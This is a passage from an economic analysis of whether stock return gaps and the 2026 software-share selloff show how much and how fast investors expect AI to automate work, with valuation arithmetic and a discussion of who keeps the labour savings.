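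Younger companies did about 7% worse than older ones, and smaller companies about 7% worse than larger ones. The researchers think ChatGPT had been helping younger and smaller companies catch up with established competitors. If so, part of the gain from AI would be a transfer between companies, and the conversion formula would wrongly count it as a labour saving. The 9% estimate comes from the 2023 working paper. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, who used AI less and issued fewer forecasts during the ban.

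### Companies expected to save labour

By 2025 many companies were publicly describing their savings from AI, so investors no longer had to guess which companies would use it. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs Unveils "Most Important Trade for 2026"* (2025) describes a Goldman Sachs portfolio of companies outside the technology industry that were using AI in their daily work. The storage-rental company Public Storage had used AI to help cut its labour hours by 30%. The haulage company XPO had raised productivity by 2.5 percentage points in a quarter with AI pricing and route planning.

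By late November, the portfolio had nevertheless lagged the market that year, even excluding the seven largest technology companies. Goldman believed that the companies in the portfolio could use AI to raise their earnings per share by more than the average large company could, and recommended buying it. The recommendation makes sense only if share prices did not yet reflect the full gain Goldman expected. This is probably the best evidence for the argument from small gaps, because it concerns companies actually using AI, three years after ChatGPT's release.

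The portfolio is still not a direct test, because it consists of companies that report using AI rather than those with the most exposed workforces. It includes Walmart, UPS and Starbucks, which all scored near the bottom in the ChatGPT study. The portfolio could also lag for reasons unrelated to AI.

Goldman's strategists expected AI productivity to add about 0.4% to the earnings of large American companies in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman's Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025). In the benchmark, the two companies' average profits would be about 21% higher by the end of the second year. An investor who agreed with Goldman's 2027 forecast could still expect extensive automation, but only if most of it came later.

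The results during 2026 were also weak. In August, *Gewinnexplosion dank KI?* (Werther, 2026) discussed another Goldman list of companies that could save on staff. It reported that the gains had been small so far and that investors were concentrating on AI infrastructure. In October, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had brought no financial payoff outside the technology industry, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026).

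Slok does not conclude from such results that investors expect little. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he saw market prices running ahead of actual earnings and warned of a "painful repricing" if the gains did not arrive. Weak results are evidence about what AI has done so far, and if share prices are high despite them, investors may expect a great deal.

The direction of the return gap had also changed by then. Benzinga's *Winners And Losers Of AI* (2026) describes a Goldman measure that multiplies the share of a company's work AI could do by its labour cost as a share of revenue (exposure times s in the conversion formula). Companies that score high have the most labour cost to save, yet over the six months to late February 2026, investors had punished industries with high labour costs and rewarded those with low exposure. In the first eight weeks of 2026, a fund of financial companies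 fell by almost 6% while a fund of energy companies rose by almost 20%. Commodity prices probably explain some of that difference, since funds of oil service companies and gold miners rose by more than 30%. Software companies fell furthest. Sudheer Chava, who moderated Schubert's session at the Atlanta Fed, noted that investors had once expected companies with valuable data to benefit from AI, but many of these companies lost value in February and March as AI developers moved into their markets.

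Low expectations of labour savings cannot explain a negative gap. When two companies have similar margins, the more exposed one gains more from any positive saving under the formula, so smaller savings can shrink the gap towards zero but not below it. Investors who sell labour-heavy companies because of AI must also expect those companies to lose customers or charge lower prices. In that case, a small gap may be the difference between a large expected saving and a large expected loss.

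## The case that large repricing shows markets expect fast change

American software shares lost more than a quarter of their value between late January and April 2026, mainly because investors feared that AI would replace what these companies sell. Expected losses from AI outweighed expected savings across the industry. People who expect AI to automate little work, or to take decades to do it, have no obvious reason to sell on that scale. On this view, the fall shows that investors expected a lot of change soon.

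### From legal software to trucking

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, in January 2026. Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) linked it to falling software shares as early as January 18. On Friday, January 30, Anthropic added plug-ins that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* (2026). Two European providers of legal analytics, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, fell by 14% and about 13%. The S&P 500 lost only 0.84% that day, so the overall market decline accounts for little of these losses.

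By February 5, the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for seven trading days in a row and had lost about $1 trillion since January 28, as Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters. The losses began two days before the plug-ins came out, so the plug-ins can't have caused all of them.

Over the next week, the selling spread to companies outside the software business. Most of the daily falls in the table come from Towfighi's CNN article *Why the 'AI scare trade' might not be done*. Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026) describes the same sequence industry by industry.

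| Date in February 2026 | Industry | Announcement | Falls in share prices that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | Insurance brokers | An insurance app built with ChatGPT | Arthur J. Gallagher 9.9%, Marsh 7.5% |
| Tuesday 10 | Wealth managers | Tax planning by AI, from the start-up Altruist | LPL Financial 8.8%, Raymond James 8.3%, Charles Schwab 7.4% |
| Wednesday 11 | Property services | No particular product | Cushman & Wakefield 13.8%, Jones Lang LaSalle 12.5%, CBRE 12.2% |
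| Thursday 12 | Logistics | Freight software from Algorhythm Holdings | RXO 20.5%, C.H. Robinson 14.5% |

Some of the announcements came from small companies. Algorhythm had a market value of $6 million and had until recently sold karaoke machines. It said its software had raised customers' freight volumes by 300% to 400% without a matching increase in staff. Reuters attributed the fall in insurance shares to the start-up Insurify, while analysts at the bank UBS attributed it to Tuio, a start-up in Madrid. The size of these falls is therefore weak evidence of how good any one product was, and better evidence that investors were already worried about AI and ready to sell.

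By mid-February the software index had lost about $2 trillion from its October peak, half of it within two weeks, according to Reuters. JPMorgan strategists called the 34% decline in software shares the largest 12-month fall outside a recession in more than 30 years. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout*, quotes their note but says the whole $2 trillion was lost in a single week, whereas JPMorgan counted from the peak. Traders called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription.

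Kitco's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reports that software shares trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points over three months, close to the worst figure in three decades of data. That gap is almost five times as large as the one after ChatGPT's release, when the more exposed firms did better. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because nobody had ranked the companies by an exposure score before the fall, and the press identified the exposed companies partly by which shares had dropped.

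A comparison of lenders avoids this problem. The Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) sorts 37 listed funds that lend to private companies by their exposure to software companies in the third quarter of 2025, before the fall. From October 1 to March 5, the more exposed half did around 5 percentage points worse than the other half. Lenders lose money mainly when borrowers cannot repay, so investors apparently feared that some software companies would fail, not just grow slowly.

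### From a lower valuation to a growth forecast

According to Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (February 18, 2026), software valuations at their recent peak implied medium-term (2028) revenue growth of 15% to 20%, but after valuations fell, they implied only 5% to 10%.

The reasoning starts from the price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's profit per share. If two groups of investors require the same return, the group that pays 30 times profit must expect faster growth than the group that pays 20 times.

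Take a hypothetical software company that will earn $1 a share next year. Its profit grows in step with its revenue, at a yearly rate h until the fifth year and at 4% after that, and investors require a return of 9%. With q for (1 + h)/1.09, the discounted profits add up to

price = (1 − q⁵)/(0.09 − h) + [q⁵/(1 + h)] × 1.04/(0.09 − 0.04)

The first term is the value of the first five years of profit, and the second uses the Gordon growth model to value all later profit. If h is 17.5%, the middle of Goldman's range for the peak, the share is worth about $31. If h is 7.5%, the middle of the range after the fall, it is worth about $22.50, or 28% less. To estimate what investors expect, an analyst works backwards from the $22.50 price to the growth rate that produces it.

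The 9% and 4% are illustrative assumptions, but the results are close to what happened. Reuters (2026) reported on February 12 that the software index had recently traded at 22.7 times forecast profit, its lowest ratio in nearly three years. The BIS found that software shares fell almost 30% between October and February.

Dhillon (2026), in *StarMine Spotlight (#006): Software Sell-Off*, found that analysts' forecasts of the software industry's profits over the next 12 months were at an all-time high in mid-February, when shares in the median company were 37.6% below their peak. The entire fall came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit.

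Slower growth in the first five years is only one possible reason for paying less. If investors still expected growth of 17.5% but required a return of 10.8% instead of 9%, the share in the example would also be worth about $22.50. Matthew Martino, the Goldman analyst who presented the growth figures, accepted that rapid innovation in AI "warrants a higher risk premium". The share would also be worth about $22.50 if only growth after the fifth year changed, from 4% to 1.7%. Gabriela Borges, who also covers software at the bank, thought the dispute was mainly about these distant profits, or terminal value, in a March 9 client report (Goldman Sachs, 2026).

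JPMorgan's strategists thought that the market was "pricing in worst-case AI disruption scenarios". Goldman's figures suggest a milder view, since a company whose revenue grows by 5% to 10% a year is still expanding. In the example, investors who were sure that profits would vanish after five years would have paid only about $5 for the share, the value of the first five years' profits. Investors would pay $22.50 if they saw a one-in-three chance of that outcome and otherwise expected growth to continue as before. That is a serious risk for a large industry, but these investors would still consider survival more likely.

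### Why the sign reversed

After ChatGPT's release, companies gained market value if AI could do much of their employees' work. In 2026, companies lost value if AI could do what their customers paid them for. Both reactions make sense only if investors think AI is capable, and the same company can be exposed in both ways.

The hypothetical software firm from the conversion formula shows how. On revenue of $100, it pays $30 in wages and $50 in other costs, leaving a profit of $20. If AI saves a fifth of its wages, costs fall by $6 and profit rises to $26. But its customers and rivals have the same AI. If cheaper alternatives force the firm to cut prices by 10%, revenue falls to $90 and profit to $16, which is 20% below the original $20. Its share price would fall even though it had automated a fifth of its labour cost.

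Investors have avoided companies with high wage bills, which fits the same pattern. When shares in property services companies fell, analysts at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods said investors were examining "high-fee, labor-intensive business models" that AI might disrupt.

Strategists at Bank of America applied the same logic to global share prices. Analysts were forecasting earnings growth of 17% a year for five years, which the strategists said assumes that new profits from AI will not "cannibalize existing profit pools" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,' BofA says*). Investors were moving money into mining, utilities and chemicals, where companies depend on physical assets. The direction of the return gap still varies with the measure of exposure. Borri and colleagues report that stocks with high AI betas outperformed around major model releases.

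How much the fall in software stocks implies about automation depends on why investors expected software companies to lose revenue. These companies have traditionally charged for each user, or "seat". Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters that AI threatens this model because it lets businesses do more with fewer staff. If so, investors who forecast lower software revenue are partly forecasting fewer office workers. In the example above, a company growing at 7.5% has 30% less revenue in the fifth year than one growing at 17.5%. If unsold seats accounted for the whole shortfall, customers would have about 30% fewer people using the software than investors had expected, which would be a very large change in five years.

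Other explanations of the selloff require no loss of office jobs. According to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, investors feared that customers might use AI to write their own applications instead of buying them. Martino's explanation was that workers might give their instructions to an AI agent that only fetches data from the older software, which could then no longer command a high price. In both cases revenue moves to another supplier or back to the customer, and the customer's staff might stay the same. Borges doubted that seats could disappear without some benefit to software companies, because customers can cut staff and stay productive only if software does more of the work.

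Property shares had the clearest link to employment. Bob Sulentic, the chief executive of CBRE, told analysts on February 12 that fewer office workers in the long run would mean less demand for office space, according to Towfighi. Investors who sold CBRE's shares for this reason expected other companies to automate. But Sulentic was describing a long-term trend, so even these sales don't necessarily imply fast change.

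### The recovery

*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* describes how software shares fell again between February 20 and 24, then rebounded slightly when Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the companies whose shares had fallen. The index bottomed in April, more than 26% below its late-January level. Goldman's estimate of 5% to 10% growth dates from February, so prices at the April low probably implied less growth than that. Later in April, Saxo (2026) saw prices stabilising as investors began to separate companies with their own data and deep ties to customers' work from companies whose products were easier to automate.

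A sustained recovery began in late June. The index had its best quarter since the spring of 2020 from July through September, and on October 6 it reached its highest level since November 2025, according to Jose. It was then up 5% for the year, compared with 87.5% for an index of chipmakers, and remained below its October 2025 peak.

By the end of November investors were uneasy about AI for other reasons, including turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia and the financing of data centres. Worries about AI replacing subscription software had fluctuated over the year, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026). Some analysts hoped a good quarter from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, would reassure shareholders.

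On December 2, Salesforce reported 13% revenue growth and earnings per share well above forecasts, but it expected growth of only 8% to 10% in the following quarter. Its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Two days later they were down nearly 28% for the year (Jadeja, 2026, *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*). They had been down about 30% in mid-February, so Salesforce had largely missed the index's recovery.

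### What the rebound implies

The index had recovered by October, and an investor who took the February prices as a considered forecast of fast change has to explain why. Better earnings explain only part of the recovery. Analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October, which makes the expected profit about 6% higher. Later, larger profits were also half a year closer, which adds about 8% at a growth rate of 17.5%. Together these would raise share prices by about 15%, but the index had to rise by 35% to make up a loss of 26%. Investors must therefore also have become willing to pay more for each dollar of expected profit, which means that their view of distant profits, or of the risk, had largely reversed within six months.

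**Investors may have dropped the forecast.** Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the technology research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the disruption "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street had expected. Investors would also have bought the shares back if they still expected AI to replace much of today's software, but ten years later than they had feared. The rebound in software shares is therefore stronger evidence against very fast replacement than against extensive replacement.

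There is also good evidence that the fall was an overreaction. Investors sold almost everything that might be exposed, on news as slight as Algorhythm's, and a strategist at Barclays called this attitude "sell first think later". Singh and Ahmed reported that investors who had borrowed to buy shares and other assets were being forced to sell quickly, and bitcoin fell by 13% on the same day that the software index fell by 4.6%. JPMorgan's strategists also thought that investors rapidly cutting risk had made the decline worse. The part of the fall caused by these pressures does not reflect expectations about AI.

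In the first week of February Ben Snider, Goldman's chief strategist for American shares, pointed out that good earnings alone could not prove that investors had overreacted, because the feared losses lay further ahead. In the bank's March report he compared software with industries such as newspapers, where share prices stabilised only once earnings did. Earnings for the software industry as a whole then rose in 2026, meeting Borges's condition that "the numbers need to contradict the narrative", and shares recovered, as Snider's comparison would predict.

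**Particular companies may have adapted.** The shares that fell together in February did not recover together, as they should have if investors had simply stopped worrying. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, were down 12% for the year in mid-February and had more than doubled by October, while shares in Salesforce had made almost no lasting recovery. According to Saxo, Anthropic's Mythos model at first added to the fear of disruption. By November, analysts told MarketWatch, investors had come to see cybersecurity as something companies need before they can adopt AI, and the release of Mythos had helped persuade them. Investors still thought the technology was powerful but had changed their minds about who would profit from it.

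The effect of AI on Salesforce itself is harder to judge. Henriques (2026) argues in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that the company benefits from AI agents because they need the customer records it holds. Yearly revenue from Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch. That growth is fast, but $1.5 billion is only about 3% of the company's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Agentforce revenue may also replace some of what customers would have spent on seats, although chief executive Marc Benioff called the seats "durable" in December.

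Goldman estimated that prices at the peak implied growth of 15% to 20% across the industry. Salesforce grew by 13% in its latest quarter, and its forecast of 8% to 10% is within the range Goldman estimated from prices after the fall. Salesforce's lower valuation in February now looks more accurate than its valuation at the peak. However, the slowdown is weak evidence of replacement by AI. Borges noted in March that revenue growth in the software industry had slowed for 14 consecutive quarters, so the trend began well before AI agents could do much office work.

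Earnings since February best support the third explanation and suggest that the original fall included a good deal of overreaction. They rule out an industry collapse in 2026, which very few forecasts depended on, but they cannot test what investors believed about 2030. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Reuters that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when additional data centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

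## The case that comparing stocks cannot reveal economy-wide expectations

People use gaps in stock returns between companies to argue both that investors expect little automation and that they expect a lot. Some economists object that no gap of any size can show which view is right. AI may change the value of every company at once, and subtracting one group's return from another's removes that shared change.

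Suppose that news about AI changes the value of company i by

a + b·x_i

where x_i is the company's exposure, b is the extra change in value for each unit of exposure, and a is the common component. The return gap between a more exposed group (H) and a less exposed group (L) is then

(a + b·x_H) − (a + b·x_L) = b(x_H − x_L)

The common component cancels out, so the gap is the same whatever the value of a.

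Two groups of companies might differ in exposure by 25 points. If exposure is measured from the level of the less exposed group, x_L is 0 and x_H is 0.25. With b at 0.20, the gap in returns is 5 points. If a is zero, the more exposed companies gain 5% and the rest gain nothing, as might happen if investors expected a modest saving on office work. If a is 100%, the more exposed companies gain 105% and the rest gain 100%. Investors who doubled the value of every company would presumably expect AI to change the whole economy. A researcher who bought $100 of the more exposed stocks and shorted $100 of the others would earn $5 in either case. Dividing one group's value by the other's would be even more misleading, because the more exposed stocks would be 5% ahead in the first case ($105 against $100) but only 2.5% ahead in the second ($205 against $200).

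The common component can also be negative. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the exposed companies gain 2.5% by taking business from rivals that lose 2.5%. The gap is again 5 points, but AI has added nothing to the groups' combined value. Borri and colleagues accept that the high returns on exposed stocks may partly reflect investors' revised views about which firms' cash flows AI will raise and which it will displace. Investors can revise those views a great deal without changing their forecast for the economy.

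The whole market clearly did not double when ChatGPT came out, but a smaller rise shared by all stocks would be much harder to detect. If the market typically moves by 1% a day for unrelated reasons, it typically moves by about 3% over 11 trading days, so a 3% rise due to AI could easily pass for ordinary variation. If the most exposed companies make up a fifth of the market's value, a 5% gain for them alone adds 1% to the market. The unnoticed 3% rise would then be worth three times as much as the gain that researchers measured.

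### The missing intercept

Macroeconomists face the same difficulty when they compare regions. *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2014) uses American military buildups, which raise spending much more in some states than in others, to estimate the effect of government spending. For each extra dollar of spending, a state's output rose by about $1.50 relative to output elsewhere. But the Federal Reserve may respond to a buildup by raising interest rates, and Congress may raise taxes to pay for it. Higher interest rates and taxes affect all states, so the comparison leaves them out, and the effect on national output could be well below $1.50.

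*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) uses a simple model to show how much regional and national effects can differ. In the model, a dollar of government spending in one region raises output there by a dollar. Each dollar of national spending also leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which lowers output by θ dollars, where θ is between 0 and 1. The national effect is therefore 1 − θ dollars. Comparing regions gives an estimate of one dollar whether the national effect is 90 cents or 10 cents.

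In a graph of the companies' gains against their exposure, a is the intercept, the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. In *The Missing Intercept*, Wolf (2023) uses the term for effects that comparisons between households, firms or regions miss because they reach all of them, such as changes in prices and labour demand. The missing part isn't always large. Wolf studied the tax rebates that the American government sent out in 2008, using household data on how much the recipients spent and separate research suggesting that government purchases raise output by about the amount spent. Wolf concluded that the rebates' effect on everyone else's spending was close to zero.

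That conclusion needed evidence from outside the household comparison, as well as strong assumptions. Households and the government had to buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate, and their spending had to have the same effect on how much people wanted to work. No comparable body of research estimates the effect that AI news has on all share prices alike.

Finance has a version of this problem, which Haddad, He and colleagues (2026) call a "missing-coefficient problem" in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*. They show that comparing similar assets reveals how investors' demand for one asset responds relative to the others, but not how investors substitute between assets more broadly. To solve the problem, researchers have to follow whole portfolios over time.

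When investors reacted to tariffs in 2018 and 2019, much of the fall in stock prices was shared across companies. Amiti, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Protection, Stock Market Returns, and Welfare*, added up American market returns on the eleven days when the United States or China announced new tariffs. The market fell by 11.5% in total, a loss of $4.2 trillion. Companies that imported from China, exported to it or sold goods there did significantly worse than others, but the losses were broad. Looking only at the difference between companies would have missed the loss they shared.

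Amiti and colleagues could measure this shared loss because the news arrived on known days. Prices hardly moved in the days before the announcements, and they did not recover in the following week. In a million random draws of eleven trading days, fewer than one in ten thousand produced a worse total. AI news is harder to date, as with the gains that came before GPT-4's release.

### Narrower differences under broad automation

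The return gap also depends on how much companies differ in exposure, and they may differ less as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work. If AI could do everything, every company's exposure would be 100%, and there would be no less exposed companies to compare. Matthes and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it works only if some regions are more exposed than others to changes in national spending.

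The conversion formula shows how this could happen. The table starts from the benchmark for rapid automation and varies only the exposed shares and the saving. In each pair of figures, the more exposed company comes first.

| Exposed share of labour cost | Saving on exposed labour cost | Total labour cost saved | Rise in company value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 20% | 10% | 4.5% and 2% | 9% and 4% | 5 points |
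| 45% and 20% | 80% | 36% and 16% | 75% and 33% | 42 points |
| 80% and 65% | 80% | 64% and 52% | 133% and 108% | 25 points |
| 95% and 92% | 80% | 76% and 74% | 158% and 153% | 5 points |

In the top row, AI hardly changes either company. In the bottom row, it saves about three quarters of all labour cost and more than doubles both companies' value. The gap between the companies is 5 points in both rows. If investors came to expect more automation, that could therefore shrink the gap.

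Using old exposure scores would also distort the estimate of b. If investors now thought the true difference in exposure between the groups was 3 points, a 5-point return gap would imply a b of about 1.67. A researcher who still used the 18.4-point difference from the ChatGPT study would get 0.27, about a sixth of the effect investors had in mind.

Exposures converge only if AI can do both physical and office work. In the ChatGPT study, office occupations were far more exposed than manual and service ones. If investors expected AI to take over office work and little else, companies' exposures would differ more than they do now. With exposed shares of 90% and 40%, the gap in the example would be 83 points. Convergence is therefore a poor explanation of a small gap if investors expect AI to automate offices first and factories much later. If investors had raised their forecasts gradually, the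 gap should also have widened towards 42 points before it narrowed.

Even if AI could do all the work everywhere, companies would not all gain equally, because their labour costs and profit margins would still differ. In the earlier example, an 80% saving would raise the hypothetical software firm's value by 100% and the low-margin retailer's by 200%. A portfolio that bought software firms for their high exposure scores and sold retailers short would therefore lose heavily. Researchers could still find a large difference between companies, but only by sorting them by labour cost relative to profit.

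### Gains outside the portfolio

A long-short portfolio contains only listed stocks, usually from one country. Suppose investors expected AI to create $10 trillion of value, with $1 trillion going to the exposed American companies. The return gap could be the same as if they expected AI to create only $1 trillion, all of it going to those companies. The other $9 trillion might go to foreign companies, private AI companies, companies that don't exist yet, or workers and customers.

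Suppose a private AI company grows to be worth $1.5 trillion before it sells shares to the public. Investors may have come to expect more automation over that period, but none of the company's growth contributed to the return on a portfolio of listed stocks.

Listing does not add those earlier gains to the record, because a portfolio that buys the shares at the market price earns only later gains. If the company joined a group of stocks otherwise worth $13.5 trillion and its shares then rose by 20%, that rise would add 2 percentage points to the group's return. A similar rise a year before the listing would have added nothing. Return gaps from before and after such a listing are therefore not fully comparable, even if researchers use the same exposure measure.

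*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish) illustrates this problem with OpenAI. If investors expected transformative AI within twelve months, but only from a company without listed shares, no stock index would reflect their forecast. Private AI investment has since become very large. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an estimate of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025.

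Some of the value created at private companies reaches listed ones. In a comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, one reader argued that chipmakers' shares remain informative because most chipmakers are listed and demand for their products rises whoever builds the best AI. Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% since the reader suggested following chipmakers less than a year earlier. The reader's argument is fair for investors who want to know whether spending on AI will grow, but chipmakers' shares are less useful for estimating automation, because chipmakers profit from AI developers' spending whether or not the developers' customers save any labour.

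Leaving out private companies can make the gap too large as well as too small. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) describes investors who fear that a sudden advance in AI will reduce their income while enriching the owners of private AI companies. They cannot buy shares in those companies, so they buy listed AI stocks as partial insurance, which pushes up the price. In the model, the advance raises total consumption by half but lowers the typical investor's by a quarter. A 1% chance of the advance in each period is enough to make the price-dividend ratio of AI stocks roughly double that of other stocks. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's specification, and Chen warns in the preface of small mathematical errors, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

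### Interest rates and the market's own level

The return gap leaves out the common component, but Chow and colleagues think that looking at the level of the whole market would not work either. In their essay, they call extracting AI forecasts from share prices "simply futile" and give three reasons besides the problem of private companies.

Share prices may not rise even if investors expect transformative AI. One reason is that AI could cause human extinction, which would make all shares worthless. Suppose investors think AI will raise every company's value by half if it goes well, but see a one-in-three chance that it soon kills everyone. The market should then be worth 1.5 × 2/3 of its former value, which is no change, even though investors expect AI to have enormous effects. Another reason is that successful AI companies may not keep their profits. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had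 promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI.

The last reason is that expected growth also raises interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so rates have to rise to persuade them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three economists, explains that higher rates could lower share values by more than higher profits raise them. The result depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In the standard model, an extra percentage point of growth raises interest rates by one point divided by this elasticity, so share values fall if the elasticity is below one and rise if it is above one. The paper prints this condition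 in reverse, but its example, in which an elasticity of 0.1 makes share prices fall strongly, fits the version here.

If growth for the $80 share in the earlier Gordon growth example rises from 3% to 4% and the elasticity is 2, the required return rises from 8% to 8.5% and the share is worth about $89. If the elasticity is 0.5, the required return rises to 10% and the share is worth about $67. If the elasticity is 0.1, the share is worth about $29.

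The evidence in the 2023 paper does not support the large falls. Chow and colleagues compared forecasters' growth expectations with real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) in many countries. On average, real rates rose by about half a percentage point when expected growth rose by one point. That corresponds to an elasticity of almost 2, and would raise the $80 share to about $88. But their estimates come from ordinary changes in growth, and they define transformative AI as raising world growth above 30% a year, so nobody knows whether the same relationship would hold at that speed.

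Other recent research also casts doubt on a simple link between interest rates and share prices. Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, attribute only 35% of the decline in American interest rates to pure discounting, and conclude that only a fraction of the decline passed directly into share values. AI might not even raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so they discount company profits heavily despite the low safe rate.

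A reader of the essay suggested comparing AI stocks with other stocks to avoid the problem of interest rates, since higher rates affect both groups. This works only if they affect both groups equally. Suppose two shares each cost $80 and have a required return of 8%. One pays a $4 dividend next year that grows by 3% a year, while the other pays $2.40 that grows by 5% a year, so more of its value lies in the distant future. If the required return on both rises to 9%, the first share loses 17% and the second loses 25%. This 8-point gap would appear even if investors expected AI to help both companies equally. If exposed companies tend to have more distant profits, the gap between their returns and those of other companies will still include part of the interest-rate effect.

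### What would connect the gap to the whole economy

The return gap is still good evidence about b. For the 11 days after ChatGPT's release, a 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from about 2.8% to 6.9%. Dividing by the 18.4-point difference in exposure gives a b between 0.15 and 0.37, while the benchmark for rapid automation implies a b of 1.67. Whatever happened to the common component, investors revised their view of exposed companies by far less than that benchmark in those two weeks.

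Such an estimate can rule out some theories but cannot establish one. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) argue in *Identification in Macroeconomics* that economists should use comparisons between regions this way. A textbook model in which people respond to federal purchases by working less on other things predicts a relative effect of less than a dollar for each dollar spent. The estimate of $1.50 counts against that model, but it does not show how much military spending raises national output.

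To estimate a from b, a researcher has to assume how AI affects a company with no exposed work. If such a company gains nothing and x counts all of a company's exposed work, then a is zero and each company's gain depends only on b and x. A b of 0.26, the middle of the range above, would then mean that ChatGPT raised the value of the most exposed group by about 12%, the least exposed by about 7% and the whole market by roughly 9%. But the S&P 500 fell by almost 6% in December 2022. Unrelated bad news may have outweighed a 9% gain, but it seems more likely that companies with little exposed work gained less than this assumption implies, or lost value.

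Under the weaker assumption that AI news does not harm the less exposed companies, we can conclude only that the more exposed ones gained at least 5%. But if the news does harm the less exposed companies, for instance because exposed rivals take their customers, the true gain is smaller than the 5% gap.

A full theory also needs assumptions about how much of the gain goes to workers, customers and unlisted companies, whether b stays the same as AI spreads to new kinds of work, and how faster growth changes the return that investors require. Bond yields or investment in AI could also provide evidence on the common component, although *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that yields fell around releases of proprietary models and rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

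Amiti and colleagues built a theory of this kind for tariffs. They separately estimated how the tariff announcements changed discount rates so that they could calculate the change in companies' expected cash flows. In their model, wages depend on those cash flows, so they could add up the effects on workers and shareholders, and they estimated that the trade war lowered American welfare by 3.9%. To check the cash-flow estimates, they looked at companies' later profits, which fell on average by about as much as the share prices had implied. A similar calculation for AI would be harder to defend, because it would need a stable relationship between company cash flows and wages, and automation could raise cash flows while lowering wages.

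## Who keeps the gains: shareholders, workers or customers

When AI saves a company $100 in labour costs, its shareholders may keep all of it or almost none. The 42% benchmark for rapid and extensive automation assumes that they keep all of it, a retained share (φ) of 1. If φ is about 0.12, the same automation produces only the 5% gap that researchers observed after ChatGPT's release. People who disagree about how much automation investors expect may therefore actually disagree about how much of the savings shareholders will keep.

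### Dividing $100

Suppose new software lets a company produce the same output while spending $100 less a year on labour. If no other company has the software, its rivals still have their old costs and cannot afford to charge less. The company therefore doesn't have to cut its price, and it keeps the $100.

That changes when the rivals buy the same software. Each company can then cut its price a little, win customers and still earn more than before, so the others have to follow. If products were identical and new companies could enter freely, prices would fall until customers received the whole $100. Competition is weaker in most industries. If it passes on three quarters of the saving, customers get $75 and shareholders $25.

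Employees who are hard to replace, or who have a strong union, can also ask for part of the saving. If they get a tenth of the saving in higher pay, shareholders are left with $15. But AI may also weaken employees' bargaining position, because their employer may threaten to automate their jobs next. If that threat lowered other pay at the company by $10, and competition didn't force the company to pass the money on to customers, shareholders could gain more than AI had saved, which would put φ above 1.

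The AI supplier also takes part of the savings. A supplier without competitors could charge almost $100, because the company gains from buying the software at any price below that. Competition between suppliers pushes the price towards the cost of running the software. Suppose the price is $20. The company's rivals pay it too, so $80 of savings remains for shareholders, workers and customers, and each group gets a fifth less.

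| Situation | Customers | Workers | AI supplier | Shareholders | Gap under the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company automates | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | 42% |
| All rivals automate | $75 | $0 | $0 | $25 | 10% |
| Workers also get higher pay | $75 | $10 | $0 | $15 | 6% |
| The supplier also charges | $60 | $8 | $20 | $12 | 5% |

The last column multiplies the 42% benchmark by φ. Investors in the top and bottom rows expect the same technology and loss of work, but the return gap in the bottom row is about an eighth as large.

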